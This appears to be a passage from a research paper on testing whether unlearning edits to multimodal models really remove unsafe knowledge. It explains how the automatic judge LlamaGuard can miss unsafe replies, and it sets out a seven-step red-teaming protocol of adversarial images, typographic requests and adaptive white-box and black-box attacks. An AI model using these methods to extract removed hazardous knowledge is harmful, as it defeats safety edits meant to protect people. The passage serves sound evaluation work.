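An automatic judge can report a success rate of 0% even when some replies are unsafe, because it can miss them. With CrossInf at its best settings, LlamaGuard flagged none of the replies to varied pictures of written requests, of which there were probably 104 per model. Suppose that ten replies from one model were unsafe and that LlamaGuard missed each with a probability of 74%, independently of the others. It would miss all ten about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. If five were unsafe, it would miss them all about 22% of the time. A reported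 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of several percent, and perhaps as much as 10%.

The result still suggests that CrossInf improves on plain unlearning, after which the same judge flagged 17 of LLaVA's replies to the same pictures. But it doesn't show that CrossInf eliminated unsafe replies. Many of the unflagged replies weren't refusals, and people would have to read them to tell which were nonsense and which gave partial help that LlamaGuard missed.

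It is tempting to correct a reported rate with the judge's known errors. If $q$ is the share of replies it flags, $r$ its recall and $f$ the share of safe replies it flags by mistake, an estimate of the true share of unsafe replies is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

For LlamaGuard, $f$ was 2.9% overall, and its miss rate of 74% after unlearning gives a recall of 26%. Correcting with these rates would raise LLaVA's reported 16.3% after plain unlearning to 58%, but it would raise IDEFICS's reported 39.4% to 158%, which is impossible. LlamaGuard must have caught a larger share of the unsafe replies in that test than in the annotated sample as a whole. Error rates from one model or type of picture therefore can't safely be used to correct the results for another, so each experiment needs its own human labels.

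### A protocol for testing an edit

A test that avoids these problems could follow seven steps:

1. Measure clean performance first. Ask the original and the edited model every question with unaltered inputs, in the format that the attack will use. If the original model rarely gives the right answer, choose other questions. Report how far the attack raises the edited model's accuracy, along with the final rate.
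2. Attack a retain-only model in the same way, fitting a new perturbation to it with the same budget. The difference between the two models is the evidence that something survived the edit. To detect a difference as large as RMU's 14.6 points in four out of five experiments, a researcher would need about 170 examples per model, not 48. For a large image generator, run the comparison on a smaller model, and use random controls on the full-sized one.
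3. Keep the test examples separate from those used to fit the attack. Split them by person or object, so that two questions about one person never fall on both sides. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing an "injection budget", a limit on the information that an attack may supply. A report should at least state the number of fitting examples, the size of the perturbation and the number of search steps. Repeating the attack on a blank image or the wrong person's photograph shows whether the answer depends on recognising the subject.
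4. Use several styles of each type of input and report them separately. For written requests, vary the layout, font, language and wording. For adversarial images, vary the size of the perturbation and the search method. For unfamiliar images, include other collections, drawings and odd scenes. Keep at least one style out of all development work, and ask for answers in more than one format.
5. Let the attacker adapt to the defence. A white-box attacker should be able to compute gradients through the edited model and prepare for any noise removal or detector. A black-box attacker should have a stated number of queries and be able to try again after a failure. Give results for each level of access, since a failed black-box attack says little about a model with public weights.
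6. Measure what the edit damaged. Include general benchmarks, close lookalikes of the target, and questions that the model should still answer under the same attack. A model that fails all of these hasn't shown selective forgetting, however well it resists.
7. Have people check the judging. They should read a random sample of replies from every model and type of attack without knowing the source, and the sample should include replies that the automatic judge passed as well as those it flagged. Report the judge's precision and recall separately for edited models. If people read 100 randomly chosen replies that the judge had passed and find none unsafe, the true share of unsafe replies among those it passed is probably below 3%.
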